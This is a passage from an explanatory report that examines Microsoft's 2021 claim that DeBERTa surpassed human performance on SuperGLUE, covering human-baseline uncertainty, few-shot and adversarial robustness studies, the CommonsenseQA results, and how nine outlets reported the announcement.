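$$P = p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

If their mistakes were independent, five people who are each right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time by majority vote. The real gain is smaller because people tend to get the same confusing questions wrong. Still, a typical crowdworker would probably have scored lower than the panel, so DeBERTa would have beaten that person by more than a tenth of a point. The ensemble also pools several sets of answers, so it is arguably the fairer comparison with a panel.

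The choice of tasks also favoured people, because Wang and colleagues had dropped those that BERT already did well on. On one of them, a test of whether two similar-looking sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. If the benchmark had kept such tasks, machines would have passed people on it sooner.

Later models did better than DeBERTa. By the time Tedeschi and colleagues wrote, people had dropped to eighth place on the leaderboard. The five best systems included Microsoft's T-NLRv5, and between them they had passed the human scores on CB and RTE, where DeBERTa had trailed. Without MultiRC, three of the five still lead people by 0.1 to 0.7 points, if one counts only the first measure on CB and ReCoRD. The machine lead therefore no longer depended on a single task, though it was still measured against the same human estimates. None of the five matched people on COPA,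 WiC or WSC.

The progress since 2019, when the gap was nearly 20 points, is also much larger than any of these uncertainties. On WSC, Wang and colleagues' best system did slightly worse than giving the most common answer every time, whereas DeBERTa scored 95.9. If a better study had put the human average two points higher, at 91.8, DeBERTa would clearly have lost but still closed nine-tenths of the gap in under two years.

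Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that the evidence does not show people to be better either.

### What newer standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts, and they say much of the standard applies to other fields. They criticize developers for describing models as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. Under the standard, a report that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were, how they were recruited, how they took the test, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. They also recommend reporting the uncertainty in the model's own score.

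Wang and colleagues documented SuperGLUE's human baseline fairly well, publishing their recruitment method, pay, practice procedure and full instructions. The comparison with DeBERTa is weaker, because He and colleagues reported the two averages without a margin of error and did not mention that the human samples were smaller. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, includes questions about how a report accounts for uncertainty when it compares systems and how the scope of a test could change the ranking. For DeBERTa, leaving out one task reverses the result.

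Tedeschi and colleagues also want benchmark creators to publish each annotator's answers, pay and background. Other researchers could then compare DeBERTa with people on the same 100 BoolQ questions, and see the best and worst annotators' scores in addition to the panel's.

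## What limits did the authors state, and what did the press report?

Microsoft's researchers wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding, because people can do a new task with few examples or none. Later in 2021, Microsoft researchers published supporting evidence from a smaller DeBERTa, which did far worse than people on most tasks after training on ten examples. Of nine technology outlets that covered the announcement, four quoted the caveat and one quoted someone outside Microsoft.

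### The caveat

In Microsoft's post, the caveat directly follows the "milestone toward general AI" claim. The DeBERTa paper uses the same wording in its conclusion. The caveat is missing from the paper's abstract and the opening of the post, so anyone who read only those parts saw the claim without it.

The researchers wrote that people are "extremely good" at using what they learned from other tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration. SuperGLUE did not test whether DeBERTa could do this, because the researchers fine-tuned it on at least 250 labelled examples of each task. The crowdworkers that SuperGLUE's creators hired practised on 30 at most.

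He and colleagues call this ability compositional generalization, and define it as handling new combinations (new tasks) of familiar parts (subtasks or basic skills). Other researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for the ability to understand new combinations of known words and rules. For example, someone who learns a made-up verb, "to blick", immediately understands "blick twice". Applying the term to whole tasks brings it close to few-shot learning, which means doing a task after seeing only a handful of examples. It is easy to check that people can learn this way, but the paper offers no evidence that they do it by recombining simpler skills.

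As a remedy, the researchers suggested building "compositional structures" into DeBERTa more explicitly, which might let it combine neural and symbolic computation. Neural computation uses learned numbers, and symbolic computation applies explicit rules to separate symbols, as in algebra. The researchers gave no design and ran no experiment. They may have had something like tensor product representations in mind, because a footnote elsewhere in the paper compares these with DeBERTa's separate vectors for content and position. That technique, which dates from 1990, multiplies a vector for each item by a vector for its role, so that a network can keep track of which word has which role.

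### Learning from ten examples

Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested few-shot ability directly in *CLUES*. All of them worked at Microsoft Research, and two had helped build DeBERTa. They wrote that the narrow range of tasks in existing benchmarks and the large training sets that models need "severely undermine claims of achieving broad human-level performance".

The researchers gave people and models the same 10, 20 or 30 labelled examples of six tasks, then the same test questions. Three crowdworkers, paid $12 an hour, took each version of the test, and the human score is the average of their scores rather than the result of a majority vote. The researchers trained each model on five different sets of examples and averaged the results. Their DeBERTa had 400 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the announced model.

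| Task | People, no examples | People, 10 examples | DeBERTa, 10 examples | DeBERTa, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a review positive or negative? | 83.5 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 91.9 |
| MNLI: does one text support another, contradict it or neither? | 64.4 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 88.1 |
| CoNLL03: find names in news | 85.4 | 87.7 | 50.1 | 93.6 |
| WikiANN: find names in Wikipedia | 82.2 | 81.4 | 58.5 | 91.1 |
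| SQuADv2: answer questions on Wikipedia passages | 70.6 | 71.9 | 41.4 | 90.0 |
| ReCoRD: supply a missing name from a news article | 94.6 | 94.1 | 15.7 | 80.7 |

DeBERTa scored lower on both name-finding tests than a system that answered "none" every time would. Such a system would score 51.3 on CoNLL03 and 62.8 on WikiANN, because many of the test questions have no name to find.

ReCoRD is also a SuperGLUE task, and there the large DeBERTa beat people. In CLUES, people scored 94.6 without a single example and the smaller model 15.7 with ten. The two tests are not identical, because CLUES requires a model to mark the exact answer in the text. Even with the full training set, DeBERTa reached only 80.7 in this format, though He and colleagues had reported about 91 for a DeBERTa of similar size on ReCoRD's development set. The format may explain ten points of the shortfall, but hardly the rest.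 (Mukherjee and colleagues also write that fully trained models beat people on every task, which their own ReCoRD figures contradict.)

The training method explains part of the gap. The table's SST-2 and MNLI scores come from prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise like those used in pretraining. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same ten reviews, DeBERTa scored 43.0 on SST-2 instead of 83.4. Mukherjee and colleagues left applying the prompt-based method to the other four tasks for future work, so DeBERTa might have done better on those too.

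The human scores are also unreliable. On MNLI, they fell from 78.6 with 20 examples to 69.4 with 30, perhaps because different people took each version. DeBERTa scored 62.9 with 30 examples, 6.5 points lower. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which humans had a clear lead, so CLUES can't show how common such gaps were.

The few-shot gap was already closing on some tasks. With ten examples in its input and no further training, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 85.9 on SST-2, which was better than people. On MNLI, however, it did no better than random guessing. As of 2026, language models routinely do new tasks from a written instruction alone. The CLUES figures support what Microsoft's researchers wrote about their model in 2021, but they don't show how today's models compare with people.

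### Reworded questions

DeBERTa had another weakness, which the caveat did not cover. Changes in wording that would not mislead most people could change its answers. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured this on five GLUE tasks. The team came from the University of Illinois, Zhejiang University and Microsoft, and included one of DeBERTa's four authors.

The researchers gathered altered and specially written questions from 14 sources, with misspellings, synonyms, rearranged sentences and irrelevant additions. In one item, the model must decide whether a sentence gives the population of the Dutch Republic. The sentence breaks off before the number, so the correct answer is no. When the researchers added a meaningless web address to the question, both BERT and Facebook's improved version of it, RoBERTa, changed their answers from no to yes.

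For about two-thirds of the test, the researchers kept an altered question only if three systems built on BERT and RoBERTa got it wrong and at least four of five crowdworkers still gave the original answer. They threw out roughly nine in ten of the altered questions. DeBERTa averaged 60.9 on the finished test, compared with 92.7 on ordinary GLUE. That was still the highest score among the ten systems they tested; BERT scored 33.7.

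Crowdworkers scored between 85% and 92%, depending on the task. The score measures how often one randomly chosen worker agreed with the majority, and it includes only questions on which at least four of the five workers agreed. Because of that selection, the score should average at least 80%, however hard the questions are.

DeBERTa's score is also hard to interpret. Samuel Bowman of New York University, one of SuperGLUE's creators, explained the general problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test of its own mistakes, and similar models will also do badly, however able they are. He called absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". DeBERTa closely resembles the systems that Wang, Xu and colleagues set out to fool. On one group of questions, written by people to trick language models, it got 22.8%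 right, while random guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%. A result below chance reflects the choice of questions at least as much as the model's ability. Bowman treated ranking models with such tests as a separate issue, so his argument does not rule out DeBERTa's first place.

Bowman complained more broadly that researchers, in reaction to hype, often describe language models as weaker than they are. One cause is that they study old models. He checked ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Yet DeBERTa had far outperformed BERT, for instance on WSC, SuperGLUE's pronoun task. He thought such understatement dangerous because companies that see a system working will stop listening to critics who say it can't, even when those critics warn of real harm. He also criticised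 hype, and called Microsoft's 2018 translation paper an "especially clear example" of it.

He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say which model failed, whether better ones exist and whether the test was designed to trick it. By that rule, both CLUES and *Adversarial GLUE* need a qualification, because neither reports results for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa, which was already public. DeBERTa's developers had fine-tuned that model with SiFT, their form of adversarial training, so it might have done better on altered questions, but these results don't show whether it would have.

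### A treat for a dog

In December 2021, Microsoft's *Azure AI milestone* gave an example of a mistake by the full-size DeBERTa on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The question was "What is a treat that your dog will enjoy?", and the choices were salad, petted, affection, bone and lots of attention. DeBERTa chose "lots of attention". Eleven months after announcing that DeBERTa surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, Microsoft wrote that large language models "still struggle with commonsense knowledge about the world".

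The overall scores are better evidence than one odd answer. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa scored 83.8% on the development set. A majority vote of five people had scored 88.9% on the test set.

The team, which included three of DeBERTa's four authors, then built a system called KEAR that looks things up before it answers. For each question and candidate answer, KEAR retrieves:

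- a fact from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations, such as that dogs desire bones;
- definitions from Wiktionary;
- similar questions, with their correct answers, from training data.

KEAR adds the text it finds to the input, and a language model then scores each candidate answer. With the added text, the same DeBERTa model's score rose from 83.8% to 90.8% on the development set. This is a modest version of the combination of neural and symbolic methods that He and colleagues had suggested, since the facts are kept outside the network as readable text. The added text also makes the test easier. For the dog question, KEAR found "What do dogs like to eat? bones" among the training questions, which nearly gives away the answer.

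Microsoft announced that KEAR had surpassed people on CommonsenseQA, scoring 89.4% to their 88.9%. The winning entry was a majority vote of 39 models, 27 of them versions of DeBERTa. A single KEAR model scored 86.1%, below the human figure. CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions, 9,741 of them for training, so the test set can't have many more than 2,000. At that size, a score near 89% has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, which is larger than KEAR's 0.5-point lead. As with SuperGLUE, the results fit the paper's word "parity" better than the word "surpasses" in the title of Microsoft's post.

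### What the press reported

Several outlets named the benchmark in their headlines, including HotHardware (*Microsoft AI Surpasses Humans In Natural Language Understanding With SuperGLUE Benchmark*), Synced (*Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark*) and Analytics India Magazine (*Microsoft's New BERT Model Surpasses Human Performance on SuperGLUE Benchmark*). Two others, Neowin (*Microsoft's AI model has outperformed humans in natural language understanding*) and Analytics Drift (*Microsoft's DeBERTa Surpasses Humans On Natural Language Understanding*), left it out, which made a narrow lead on one set of tests read as a general victory.

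The table compares these five with VentureBeat, Windows Central and two sites that mostly paraphrased Microsoft's post, WinBuzzer and MSPoweruser.

| Outlet | Quoted the caveat? | Mentioned Google's T5 + Meena? | Quoted an outsider? | DeBERTa's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Yes | Yes | Yes, Bowman | Not given |
| Windows Central | Yes | Yes, as first past people | No | 90.3, not identified as the ensemble's |
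| Neowin | Yes | Yes, as first past people | No | 89.9 and 90.3, correctly labelled |
| MSPoweruser | Yes | No | No | Both, as if for one model |
| HotHardware | No | Yes, as first past people | No | 90.3, not identified as the ensemble's |
| Synced | No | No | No | 89.9 |
| WinBuzzer | No | No | No | Both, the second mislabelled |
| Analytics Drift | No | No | No | 90.3, correctly labelled |
| Analytics India Magazine | No | No | No | Not given |

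HotHardware and WinBuzzer both quoted Microsoft's "milestone toward general AI" line but left out the caveat in the next sentence. HotHardware ended its article on the phrase. The outlets are at fault for the omission, since Microsoft had put the two statements side by side, but the company had also written a sentence that was easy to quote alone.

VentureBeat published the most thorough article. Bowman told VentureBeat that there was "no reason to believe" SuperGLUE could detect much further progress, and that no successor was coming soon. VentureBeat also described how the benchmark's creators had recruited and paid crowdworkers, and cited research suggesting that language models often memorize answers. But it did not give the scores, so its readers could not see how small the lead was. It also reported that Microsoft's team had called for new benchmarks, but the current version of Microsoft's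 post contains no such call. Microsoft edited the post in February 2021 and may have removed the passage.

Some outlets misreported the scores. WinBuzzer gave 89.9 as the model's "macro-average score" and then said it had also beaten people "in the baseline score (90.3 against 89.8)". In fact, 89.9 and 90.3 are both macro-averages, the first for the single model and the second for the ensemble. MSPoweruser copied Microsoft's sentence about the two results but cut the mention of the ensemble, so both scores seemed to belong to one model.

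Analytics Drift wrote that DeBERTa used half as much training data as RoBERTa. That is true of the smaller DeBERTa models, which He and colleagues trained on 78 gigabytes of text, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version used 160 gigabytes, about the same as RoBERTa. The paper's abstract gives the "half" figure just before it introduces the larger model, which may explain the mistake. Synced got the score right but wrote that BERT relies only on relative word positions, when it actually uses absolute positions.

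None of the nine reported that DeBERTa had scored below people on five of the eight tasks, although the paper lists every score.

### Large news organisations and later use

Web searches found no report by a large news organisation of the January announcement. Microsoft's *News & features* page for DeBERTa lists VentureBeat's article as its only outside coverage. The timing may have reduced coverage, since Microsoft published the post on the morning of the attack on the US Capitol. A similar result had attracted more attention three years earlier. Fortune (2018) covered a reading test on which Alibaba's model scored 82.44 and people scored 82.304, and noted that Microsoft had scored 82.650 on the same test.

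The result reached a wider audience in March 2021 through the AI Index, which cited human-level scores on SuperGLUE as a sign that language technology was starting to outpace its tests. Jack Clark, who worked on the index, told VentureBeat that "we're running out of tests". Axios (2021) picked up the point and reported that systems from Microsoft and Google "had surpassed humans on SuperGLUE". It did not mention the size of the lead or the caveat, but it said that a virtual assistant capable of real conversation was "still beyond the horizon".

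Researchers also repeated the claim, with varying care. In the abstract of *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues wrote without qualification that language models had achieved great success, "even surpassing human performance". Mukherjee and colleagues cited the DeBERTa paper for the same point but put "human-level" in quotation marks.
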